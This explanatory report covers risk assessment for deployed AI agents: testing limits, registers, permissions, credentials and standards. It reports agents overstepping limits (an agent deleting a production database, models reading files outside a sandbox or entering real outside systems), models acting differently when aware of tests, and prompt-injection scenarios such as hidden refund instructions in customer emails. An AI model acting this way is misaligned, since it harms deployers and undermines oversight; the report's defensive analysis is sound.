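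Testers of ordinary software choose representative cases and assume that similar cases will behave alike. They can read the code to see whether that assumption is reasonable, and for small programs they can sometimes prove it. Testers have no comparable way to determine which situations a language model will treat as similar. The PocketOS agent issued a command to delete a test volume but deleted the production database, which a person would consider a very different act.

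Developers acknowledge that testing cannot rule out every failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and it considers this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. The card also lists gaps in testing, including thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Anthropic learned from an outside partner, not from its own tests, that the model had read files outside its sandbox.

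A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic had a judge model review audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 alongside readings of the model's internal states. The judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. The awareness could make test results too flattering or make no practical difference, and the 43% figure is not enough to tell which.

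Tests are still useful. They find faults that a deployer can fix, and they can show that a particular kind of failure is uncommon under the conditions tested.

### Interactions between parts

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic statement of the fourth premise in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that the parts of some systems interact in ways operators can't foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. In such a system, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

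For example, Anthropic runs a classifier on Fable 5.1 that looks for dangerous cybersecurity content. When triggered, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This protects against misuse, but in tests the older model was easier to hijack. With the earlier coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker also came through Opus 4.8.

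The comparison probably makes Fable 5.1 look better than it is. Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models, and the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous-looking attacks. Still, a safeguard against one danger evidently increased another, and Anthropic says it is now working on the interaction. The fixed benchmark did not reveal the problem, since its success rates were nearly the same, at 0.06% through the older model and 0.07% through Fable 5.1.

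Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal for such exercises. Both arrangements were reasonable as long as the environment was sealed, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet.

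The cases were also hard to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group that had internet access and included the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Perrow's argument is weaker where a deployer can loosen the coupling. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, gives people time to respond whether or not anyone foresaw the combination of failures that led to the deletion. The argument applies mainly to agents that act quickly across several connected systems, and hardly to an agent that drafts one report a week for a manager to read.

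### Changes after approval

A risk assessment can quickly become outdated even if the model does not change, because deployers do not control how capable attackers become. In the same 40 scenarios, the earlier coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, and the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%.

Suppliers also make changes that a deployer could easily overlook. A new default in Anthropic's API turned on extended reasoning for its latest models unless the customer chose otherwise. Gray Swan, a specialist testing firm, missed the change and mislabelled some of its test runs as "without thinking". Anthropic published those results in earlier system cards before Gray Swan found the mistake.

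Upgrades can also improve one property and worsen another. Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5, but in tests without Anthropic's additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. IMDA recommends a formal process for managing changes, because small changes can have outsized effects as a system becomes more complex.

A deployer can sometimes stay on a fixed model version and freeze the list of tools. This removes one source of change but also gives up improvements in the model, and the emails, websites and attackers that the agent meets will still change. Change doesn't always increase risk, but it gradually makes past tests a less reliable basis for approving the system.

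### Guarantees and better models

The five premises show that some risk remains, but not that it is large. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) expect "significant residual risk" even after an organisation has applied several controls. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The three base their expectation on how quickly the field is changing, but two developments could make it too pessimistic.

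Khoo and colleagues mention that engineers have designed agents with provable resistance to prompt injection. Such a proof covers a stated property under stated assumptions. It might establish, for example, that text in a supplier's email can never change which tool an invoice agent uses next. An attacker then can't use the email to make the agent steal files during a payment task. But the email can still give a false amount, which the agent may copy into the payment form. The proof also assumes that programmers built the surrounding software correctly and that the deployer permitted the right actions.

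Parameterised queries have the same limits. They guarantee that a database won't run a customer's name as a command, but not that the customer gave their real name. That guarantee was still enough to make SQL injection rare. A deployer who can get a similar guarantee for an agent should use it, and then identify the scenarios it doesn't cover.

The other development is the steady fall in success rates. Within 15 attempts, the Gray Swan benchmark rate dropped from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. What this means for the number of incidents depends on use:

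Expected successful attacks = attacks the agents encounter × success rate

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000 malicious messages a year and obey 1% of them, resulting in ten successful attacks. A new model cuts the rate to 0.1%, so the company uses agents for ten times as much work. The agents now read 10,000 malicious messages a year and still obey ten. If the company also lets the agents make larger payments, its expected loss goes up even though the new model is one-tenth as likely to obey a malicious message.

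The calculation assumes that attacks grow in step with use. Attackers might give up if success becomes rare enough, or try harder because agents control more money. A company that keeps its use unchanged may get the full benefit of the better model. Losses can also cluster, which the average doesn't show. If one message in a thousand works against a popular model, whoever finds it can send it to every company that uses that model, so many may suffer losses in the same week.

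### Eliminating a scenario

Although a deployer can't eliminate all risk, it can eliminate particular scenarios. Safety engineers try to do this first. Their order of preference is to eliminate the hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous, then to contain it with engineering, and only then to rely on instructions. For an agent that handles invoices, the order might look like this:

| Preference | Example | What can still go wrong |
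|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | The agent has no payment tool, and an employee makes each payment | The agent prepares a wrong payment and the employee makes it |
| Substitute | A tool that pays only suppliers already on file replaces one that pays any account | The agent pays a genuine supplier twice |
| Engineer | The payment system rejects any amount above €10,000 | The agent makes wrong payments below the limit |
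| Instruct | The prompt tells the agent to check unusual invoices | The agent ignores the rule or doesn't recognise the invoice as unusual |

Further down the table, safety depends more on a person or system behaving correctly every time. At PocketOS, a token without delete permission would have blocked the command regardless of how the agent interpreted its written rules. For security reasons, David C likewise prioritizes deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

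A deployer may have good reasons to depart from this default order. Eliminating a hazard often removes the function that made the agent useful. A substitute can introduce its own hazards, as the older Claude model did when it took over requests from the newer one.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the company Terminal 3 has a payroll agent that never sees salary data. A clever message can't make the agent reveal salaries from its context (the text the model is working with), because they aren't there. This remains true even if attackers improve or the model gets worse, so nobody needs to estimate how often the agent would resist such messages.

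Salaries could still leak from the payroll system or through an employee's account, which are different scenarios with their own controls. A payment could also be wrong but within the permitted range. Suppose the rules allow monthly payments of €2,000 to €10,000, and an outdated record sets the payment at €6,000 for an employee who should receive €4,000. The payment passes because the check compares the amount with the range, not with the employee's contract. The design may even make such errors harder to catch, because an agent that can't see salaries can't detect an unusual one. Payments therefore have to be compared with contracts somewhere else.

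A deployer can support the claim that it has eliminated a particular data leak from a payroll agent by showing what data enters the agent's context. It cannot show that it has eliminated all risk from the agent, because nobody has a complete list of everything that could go wrong.

### The risk of not deploying

Not using an agent eliminates every risk that involves it, and is the right decision when an organisation can't tolerate the risk that would remain after controls. But people still have to do the work, and they can make mistakes too. When they pay invoices, for example, they can mistype an account number, approve a bill twice or believe a forged email.

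The choice is thus between two risky processes. Suppose that employees misdirect three payments in 10,000 and an agent misdirects two. The agent has the lower error rate, but its worst month may be far worse if it can repeat an error across a whole payment run before anyone notices, while employees make their mistakes one at a time. The agent's rate may also be much less certain if the company has years of records on its employees' mistakes but only a few weeks of test results for the agent.

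## Carrying out and documenting the assessment

The deployer first compares the agent with the way people do the work now. The deployer then lists what the agent can reach, describes how it could cause harm, estimates the likelihood and severity of each scenario, chooses controls and estimates the remaining risk. The assessment ends with a signed decision. The deployer documents each step because the person who signs usually hasn't done the analysis, and the next assessor needs to know which assumptions no longer hold. Earlier steps usually have to be revisited. For example, taking a tool away from the agent changes the inventory and removes every scenario that depended on the tool.

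This section illustrates the method with a fictional retailer, whose figures are all invented. The retailer wants an agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds in about 120,000 cases a year.

### Purpose and alternatives

The first entry describes what the agent is for, what it is not for, who may start it, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. These items come from a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, gave its examiners in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). A bank may record these items before deployment and again after a material change. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but its list is short enough for any deployer to use.

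The same entry covers ways to do the job without an agent. IMDA notes that a deterministic workflow serves some tasks better. The retailer could write an ordinary program that refunds any item the warehouse has scanned as returned. That program can't interpret an email about a lamp that arrived broken, but a model could read the email and fill in a form, and ordinary software could then decide on the refund. The assessor records each option and the reason for rejecting it. The assessor also records the error rate of the employees who issue refunds today, which is needed to tell later whether the agent does better or worse.

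### Inventory of tools, data and permissions

The next step is to list every tool the agent can use, the account each tool uses and what that account can do. The list should describe actions rather than just name tools because, as Khoo and colleagues point out, several search tools may do the same job, while a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent perform many different actions. The list should also record who can write to whatever the agent reads.

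| Connection | What the refund agent can do | Who can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| Customer mailbox | Read every message | Anyone with an email address |
| Order database | Read, change and delete records | Staff, the website, the warehouse |
| Refund tool | Pay any amount to any account | Nobody outside the company |
| Case notes | Read and write | The agent, after reading customers' emails |

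The retailer's agent can delete orders, though nobody intended it to, because it uses an account that an older support program needed and that has full rights over the database. The inventory should also cover passwords and tokens in files the agent can read, like the token at PocketOS.

If the retailer buys the agent from a vendor, it may not be able to fill in every row. IMDA counts limited visibility into a third party's agent as a factor that raises likelihood, so "unknown" is a finding and belongs in the table.

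Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* recommends storing the completed form in version control beside the file that sets the agent's policies. Anyone who changes a permission then sees the assessment that relied on it.

### Three ways to find scenarios

Brainstorming tends to produce the scenarios that have been in the news. Three methods search more systematically, and they find different things.

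In threat modelling, the assessor asks who would want to misuse the agent, what they would gain, and which actions would achieve it, then writes out those actions in order. For example, a fraudster might buy a cheap item, complain about it by email, and hide instructions in the email for the agent to send $2,000 to a new account. IMDA recommends threat modelling because such specific sequences lead to more targeted controls, and it lists memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise as common threats to start from. Khoo and colleagues consider the threat-modelling frameworks for agents highly complex, especially for developers without security training. Threat modelling also misses accidents, since it starts with someone who wants to do harm.

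In taint tracing, IMDA's term for tracing untrusted data, the assessor marks every input an outsider can write as untrusted, follows it through each step, and marks whatever the system produces from it as untrusted too. For the refund agent, untrusted data passes from the email to the model and then to the refund tool, where it can affect both the amount and the account number. The agent also summarises each email in the case notes and reads those notes as company data the next time that customer writes, so an instruction hidden in one email could take effect months later.

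Each place where the trail reaches a tool that can take actions is either a scenario to record or a path to remove. The retailer could remove one path by having software copy the account number from the original purchase. Tracing can't be used to rank the paths by risk, because everything a model writes after reading an untrusted email counts as untrusted, however unlikely an attack may be.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses the organisation wants to prevent, and needs no attacker and no broken part. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst names the losses and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. At the retailer, a manager sets the refund policy, the agent applies it by ordering refunds, the payment provider carries them out,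 and the warehouse reports returns. For every command in the diagram, the analyst then considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- The agent doesn't issue a refund that is due.
- It issues a refund that is not due.
- It issues a refund too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as before the returned item has arrived.
- It stops too soon or continues too long, such as by working through a batch of refunds after the manager has withdrawn the offer.

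Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each could happen. Suppose the warehouse updates its records overnight, and a customer asks for a refund twice in one day. The database doesn't yet show the first refund, so the agent pays both times. Every component worked as its builders intended, so a search for faults or attackers would probably miss this scenario. The analysis takes time and expertise, and it can be no better than the diagram it is based on.

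A small deployer can combine the methods with little effort by tracing untrusted data to every tool that takes actions, then asking STPA's four questions about each one. For the retailer, this produces three main scenarios: mistaken refunds, refunds redirected by malicious emails, and destruction of the order database.

### Rating likelihood and impact

IMDA lists factors that raise the impact or the likelihood of harm from an agent. The right-hand column applies them to the retailer.

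| | Factor | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | How much error the use tolerates, and how many critical processes depend on it | Single errors are small, but every sale depends on the order database |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data, especially with lasting memory | Names, addresses and purchases, some kept in case notes |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Sends orders to a payment provider |
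| Impact | Scope of actions: reading or writing, few or many | Pays money and changes records |
| Impact | Reversibility | Staff can recover some refunds; a deletion needs a backup |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Decides alone which customers get a refund |
| Likelihood | Complexity of the task | Applies a policy to free-form complaints |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reads email from anyone |
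| Likelihood | An outside party provides or operates the agent | Rents the model, runs the rest itself |
| Likelihood | Complexity of the system | One agent with a simple sequence of steps |

IMDA gives the factors no weights and calls the list non-exhaustive, so two assessors could rate the same agent differently. The factors are most useful for deciding how much scrutiny an agent needs. OCC (2026) suggests basing that decision on the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

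To choose controls, the assessor needs an estimate of how often each scenario will occur, preferably per year. Even a probability of 1 in 200,000 per run gives 0.6 expected events a year if the agent runs 120,000 times. The assessor also records whether each estimate came from test results, company records or a guess.

### From ratings to permissions at Dayos

In one of IMDA's case studies, a company used ratings to set an agent's permissions. Dayos, which sells business automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

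| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but acts only after an engineer approves |
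| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos gets much of the benefit this way while keeping the agent away from the most dangerous tenth of the work. It says the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well the tiers work.

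Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but revoking access doesn't bring back files that somebody has already copied, and the user who confirms the agent's proposal is the person who wanted the access. The agent also judges the urgency and complexity of each incoming ticket. If that judgement determines which permissions apply, a request for new permissions worded as a password problem could end up in Tier 1. A safer design restricts the action itself, so that the agent's account can't change permissions however the agent classifies the ticket.

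### Linking risks to controls

Dayos worked out its own ratings, but an organisation with dozens of agents may prefer a shared catalogue, such as GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. Khoo and colleagues, who introduced the framework, trace risks to three kinds of source. Components are the parts of a single agent, such as its model and tools. Design covers how agents connect, what each may access and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions a system can take by itself, such as searching the internet, running code or making business transactions.

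Each risk in the ARC register combines one of these sources with a way of failing and a resulting harm. The failure can be the agent's own error, outside manipulation, or a malfunctioning tool or resource. For example, internet access combined with outside manipulation gives "prompt injection via malicious websites", which can lead to almost any of the listed harms.

The register then lists controls for the risk. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* gives three for malicious websites. Teams can't waive the two Level 0 controls, which are using a structured search interface instead of copying whole web pages and filtering inputs for injection attempts. The third, preferring results from verified domains, is Level 1, which teams may adapt to their case. Level 2 controls are good practice, mainly for high-risk systems. GovTech wants each control to specify who does what and by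 when, so that someone can check it.

A team using the framework identifies its system's capabilities, collects the matching risks, scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below a threshold. In Khoo and colleagues' example of a research agent, 38 risks apply, and 10 pass the threshold and require 17 controls. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* works through a real fact-checking system with six agents. Six of its 35 risks remain, and four of those are forms of prompt injection.

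The threshold saves a lot of work, but it can discard risks that should be kept. In the research example, a risk counts only if it scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a rare catastrophe is excluded however severe it would be. An assessor who rated the likelihood per run of the retailer's database being deleted would call it very rare and might never consider it again. A simple remedy is to exempt scenarios with the highest impact scores from the likelihood threshold.

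Some risks have no known effective control. GovTech keeps them in the register with no control listed, so that the assessment still covers them, and the development team must decide whether to accept the residual risk. For the retailer, customers who lie are one such risk. No filter can reliably tell a true story about a broken lamp from a false one, because a false story needn't contain any suspicious text. The retailer can ask for photographs, limit how much a customer can gain by lying, leave such claims to employees, or accept the loss.

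Leaving a space empty in the register is more honest than listing a weak control for completeness. But a team that has spent months building an agent is badly placed to judge whether its risk is acceptable, so a risk owner outside the team should decide. Khoo and colleagues also suggest limiting the register to risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps out speculation, but it also leaves out some new dangers until they have harmed somebody.

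### The refund agent in numbers

The retailer now estimates its three scenarios before and after controls.

| Scenario | Cost per year before controls | Controls | Cost per year after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refunds | 0.5% of 120,000 cases × $40 = $24,000 | Staff find and reverse half of them | $12,000 |
| Refunds redirected by malicious emails | 5 × $2,000 = $10,000 | Software caps each refund at $100 | 5 × $100 = $500 |
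| Destruction of the order database | 120,000 ÷ 200,000 × $500,000 = $300,000 | The account loses its delete rights; staff test the backups | 120,000 ÷ 10,000,000 × $20,000 = $240 |
| Total | $334,000 | | $12,740 |

By this calculation, the retailer should start with the database, which accounts for 90% of the original total, though a team worried about prompt injection might have started with the emails. If the retailer adopted only one database control, removing delete rights would cut the database figure to $6,000, and testing the backups would cut it to $12,000. With all the controls in place, mistaken refunds make up 94% of the remaining total, so further spending on the database would achieve little if the estimates are right.

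The record should also include the extra work the controls create. If one case in 20 involves more than $100, the cap sends 6,000 cases a year to employees, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each.

### What the total hides

Without controls, the retailer has about a 45% chance of losing its order database at least once in the first year, if deletions happen independently. A year with one deletion costs about $534,000, and a year with none costs about $34,000. With the controls, a year with a deletion costs about $32,500, provided the backups work. If they fail, it costs more than $500,000, so the cost of the worst year depends on whether the backups work, which the total doesn't show.

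The inputs are mostly guesses. At 120,000 cases a year, a deletion with a probability of 1 in 10 million per run would occur about once in 83 years, so the retailer can't confirm that rate by watching the agent. The estimate is based on the agent's permissions, and that reasoning could be wrong. The agent might find another account that can delete orders, or it might overwrite every order with a faulty update. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the yearly cost rises from $240 to $24,000 with working backups and to $600,000 without them. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with pessimistic figures and recording both results. Here the pessimistic result gives a good reason to test the backups, even though they look almost unnecessary in the main table once the delete rights are gone.

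Attackers adapt to controls, which the table does not account for. A thief who can no longer take $2,000 at once can send 20 emails and take $100 each time. If all five thieves do this, the cost returns to $10,000, the same as without the cap. They could take far more by automating the emails. A limit on each payment therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total, for instance per recipient and per day.

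The table also leaves out scenarios that nobody listed or that cost the retailer nothing directly. It has no entries for customers who lie, leaked addresses, or customers whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund. Wrongful refusals cost customers money that the retailer keeps, so counting only the retailer's losses could make a harsher agent look better. The "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick recommend can include an allowance for forgotten losses, but harm to customers needs its own entry.

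### Colour-coded matrices

Many organisations avoid such calculations and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, impact on the other, and cells coloured green, yellow or red. Louis Anthony Cox analysed the mathematics of these matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

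Suppose an assessor rates each risk by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score. Likelihood scores 2 for a yearly probability of 1% to 10% and 4 for 50% to 90%. Impact scores 3 for losses of $10,000 to $100,000 and 4 for losses up to $1 million.

| | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 55% | $11,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | $6,050 |
| Risk B | 9% | $900,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | $81,000 |

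Risk A looks more serious than B, but B's expected loss is 13 times as large. With the fact-checking team's threshold of 9, only A would get controls. Cox showed that matrices can do worse than chance when severe losses are rare and frequent losses are small. Losses from agents often follow this pattern, with many slightly wrong refunds and, very occasionally, a lost database.

A related problem is that averaging scores can hide a severe risk. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a weighted average from 0 to 100 for each action an agent might take, with a sample rule that automatically approves anything below 30. An action that scores 100 on privacy and 10 on nine other dimensions, all equally weighted, would average 19 and be approved. To catch such cases, which a deployer using the average alone would miss, *AURA* also calculates how unevenly the scores are spread and recommends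 a targeted review when a low average conceals one or two dominant risks.

Defenders of matrices can reply that the alternative is often no analysis at all. Few teams can estimate 35 probabilities, and an exact-looking total such as $12,740 may inspire more confidence than its guessed inputs deserve. A rough ranking still helps a team decide where to spend its effort. The fact-checking team could quickly set aside the deletion of files, because its agents had read-only access, and spend its time on false information from websites. Cox's results don't rule out this use, but they do count against basing the final decision on a cell's colour, particularly for severe risks. A sensible compromise is to use the matrix for a first sort, keep every high-impact scenario regardless of likelihood, and estimate ranges in dollars for the scenarios that remain.

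### Residual risk, decision and signature

The risk register brings the results together, with one entry per scenario. This is the retailer's entry for redirected refunds:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Hidden text in a customer's email causes the agent to send a refund to a thief's account |
| Before controls | 5 a year at $2,000 each; a guess based on past email fraud, with a plausible range of 1 to 50 |
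| Control | The refund software rejects any payment above $100; the payments team installs and tests this before launch |
| After controls | $500 a year, or $10,000 if thieves split their claims |
| What could still go wrong | Many small thefts; hidden text that stays in the case notes |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service |
| Decision | Accept, once the payments team has added a daily limit per recipient |
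| Next review | In six months, or after any listed change |

A written description of the residual risk matters as much as the number, because an approver can question it in ways they can't question a score of 16. GovTech's fact-checking team named three residual risks and a response to each. Sophisticated injection could still get past the filters, so the team monitors the system for unusual activity. False information introduced early could spread through later checks, so the team collects users' feedback. The system may also misjudge specialist sources, so the team planned small pilots with subject experts before wider use.

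The decision can be to accept the risk, accept it on conditions, require more controls or refuse. Microsoft's template has signature lines for the agent's owner, security, privacy, legal and management. Having that many signatories brings in useful expertise but can leave nobody clearly responsible, so the register should still name one risk owner with the authority to refuse.

Senior managers also need to compare an agent's risks with the other risks to the business. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how risk registers for individual systems feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), this means expressing scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms. For example, managers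 can weigh "the order system is down for two days in December" against a warehouse fire more easily than they can weigh "agent risk: amber".

### What NIST and ISO/IEC require on paper

Three widely used documents cover this paperwork, and none of them prescribes the retailer's calculation.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. It describes outcomes an organisation should achieve but does not prescribe the form of the records. These outcomes include a process for deciding how much risk management a system needs given the organisation's risk tolerance, periodic review with defined roles and a set frequency, an inventory of AI systems, and a record of residual risks. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity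 and inclusion. Removing them would hardly affect the steps described here.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001, is more demanding. An organisation can have an outside auditor certify that it complies, so it needs records the auditor can inspect. These include a documented process for assessing and treating risks, the results, and an assessment of impacts on individuals and society. They also include a statement of applicability, which justifies including or excluding each control in the standard's annex, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. The standard doesn't require a particular rating method. Speeki, another compliance firm, says both rough ratings and numerical estimates are acceptable if the process is consistent and documented. The 2023 edition is current, and European standards bodies adopted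 it in 2026.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and societies. The law firm CMS explains in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that the guidance doesn't require certification. Its headings cover intended and unintended uses, data, models, the deployment environment, the people affected, benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse, and an example template.

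| | AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Voluntary framework | Standard open to certification | Guidance |
| Main records | Policies, roles, inventory, residual risks | Risk assessment and treatment, statement of applicability, impact assessment | Uses, data, people affected, benefits, harms, misuse |
| Most useful to the retailer for | Setting up the process | Proving to others that a process exists | Finding harm to customers |

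An assessor following ISO/IEC 42005 would probably have found the gap in the retailer's table, because listing the people affected would soon have brought up customers wrongly refused a refund. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an organisation follows a documented process, but not that the process found the right scenarios, so a deployer that buys an agent from a certified vendor still has to assess its own use of the agent.

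### Changes that reopen the assessment

The signature covers the agent as the assessor described it. Microsoft's template lists five reasons for a new review: a major version change, a policy update, an incident, a regulatory change and the passage of a year. For banks, Morrison Foerster mentions changes to the model, provider, data or purpose as reasons to reassess privacy. IMDA adds anomalies found during monitoring. An agent in production needs a somewhat longer list that states what to redo in each case.

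| Change | What the retailer should redo |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Tests, and every estimate that relied on them |
| New tool, account or permission | Inventory and scenarios |
| New source of text, such as attachments or a chat channel | The trace of untrusted data |
| Revised instructions or refund policy | Scenarios for mistaken and refused refunds |
| More autonomy, such as a higher cap or fewer approvals | Impact estimates and the decision itself |
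| Much higher volume | All yearly estimates |
| A supplier changes a component or its terms | Inventory and controls |
| An incident or near miss, at the retailer or elsewhere | Scenarios, and a check of the controls that should have stopped it |
| A newly published attack, or a control that fails a test | Likelihood estimates and controls |
| A new law, or a new group of customers | Purpose, people affected and legal duties |

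Not every change needs the full procedure. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions might need only a quick test, while a change that gives the agent access to bank details should go back to the risk owner. A rise in case volume is the easiest change to miss because it can happen without anyone altering the agent. If the retailer's cases grow from 120,000 to 1.2 million and nothing else changes, the expected cost of mistaken refunds rises from $12,000 to $120,000. An automatic alert at, say, 150,000 cases would send the assessment back to the risk owner long before that.

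## Limits on what an agent can reach and do

The most dependable controls on an agent, such as permissions, sandboxes and spending caps, work regardless of the model's output. Each makes the agent somewhat less useful and tends to leave a particular gap in protection.

### Deterministic and model-based controls

Suppose an agent must never delete customer records. The deployer can write "do not delete records" in the prompt, or give the agent a database credential without delete permission. The prompt instruction is a model-based control, and it fails if the model overlooks it or doesn't recognise the action as a deletion. The credential is a deterministic control, which doesn't depend on the model because the database rejects the command. IMDA advises deployers to prefer deterministic controls, especially for higher-risk actions. One practical reason it gives is that users tend to word their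 prompts differently, while an administrator can enforce one rule for everybody.

Limiting what an agent can read can also prevent more ordinary failures. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's case studies, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires, and found that it gave wrong answers when it relied on expired documents. The team recorded each document's version and expiry date so that software could pass only current documents to the agent. This keeps expired documents from the agent only if the dates are entered correctly.

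A deterministic control enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what its author intended. For example, a credential without delete rights may still allow an update that overwrites every record with blanks. An administrator can find that gap by reading the permissions and then close it, but nobody can tell from reading a prompt when a model will fail to follow it.

Fixed rules can't reliably identify some harms. An insulting reply to a customer may contain no forbidden word, while a polite reply may contain one because it quotes the customer. IMDA says model-based safeguards may be the most effective for such harms. A deployer can combine a model-based safeguard with a fixed rule by having a classifier check each reply and ordinary software withhold every reply it flags. The classifier can still miss an insult, so IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review to model-based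 safeguards.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe two common breaches: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. IMDA suggests dividing agents by function, so that the IT helpdesk agent has no access to personnel files.

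Read-only access is the simplest limit, but an agent that can read salary records can still disclose them if it can also send email. Some applications don't offer fine-grained permissions, so the deployer has to give the agent either too much access or none.

Agents' permissions tend to grow as people add tasks and forget to remove old permissions. The agencies recommend withdrawing elevated permissions as soon as a sub-task ends and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

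Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much company information as possible so they can, for example, warn engineers about a marketing campaign that clashes with an upgrade. Its public-facing agent, Howard, has a separate memory built from a special dataset. But the internal agents choose what goes into that dataset. If they include a trade secret by mistake, Howard could reveal it despite having a separate memory.

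### Identities and credentials

An agent that works through an employee's account has all of that employee's permissions, and the logs may not show whether the employee or the agent acted. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping a central record of all identities and permissions. The Five Eyes agencies recommend denying access to any agent missing from such a record and regularly comparing the record with the agents that are running.

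Identifying an agent does not determine what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take, or on whose behalf.

The agencies therefore recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, and a central service that checks identity and authority at every request, which the system in their customer-support scenario lacked. Checking every request lets an administrator withdraw access during a task. The check can't determine whether a permitted action is sensible, so a hijacked agent will pass it whenever the attacker wants something the agent is allowed to do.

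Deployers can also keep credentials away from the agent. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, describes credential injection, in which the agent sends a request with a placeholder and a separate proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key from a secure store. Because the agent never has the key, a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal it. But the proxy would add the key to a malicious request too, so it also has to restrict where requests go and what they do.

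### Agents that act for several people

Most identity systems are designed for accounts that each belong to one person, whose rights rarely change. An agent's account can serve several people and need different rights for each. For example, an agent might answer requests from a finance director and an intern in the same chat channel. If its account has the director's rights, the intern can obtain confidential forecasts by asking for them, but if it has only the rights the two share, the agent can't do tasks that require the director's additional rights.

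A better design gives the agent the rights of whoever made the request. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA also wants records of the capacity in which the agent acted. The deployer must also separate the agent's memory by user, or a forecast that the agent read for the director could turn up in an answer to the intern.

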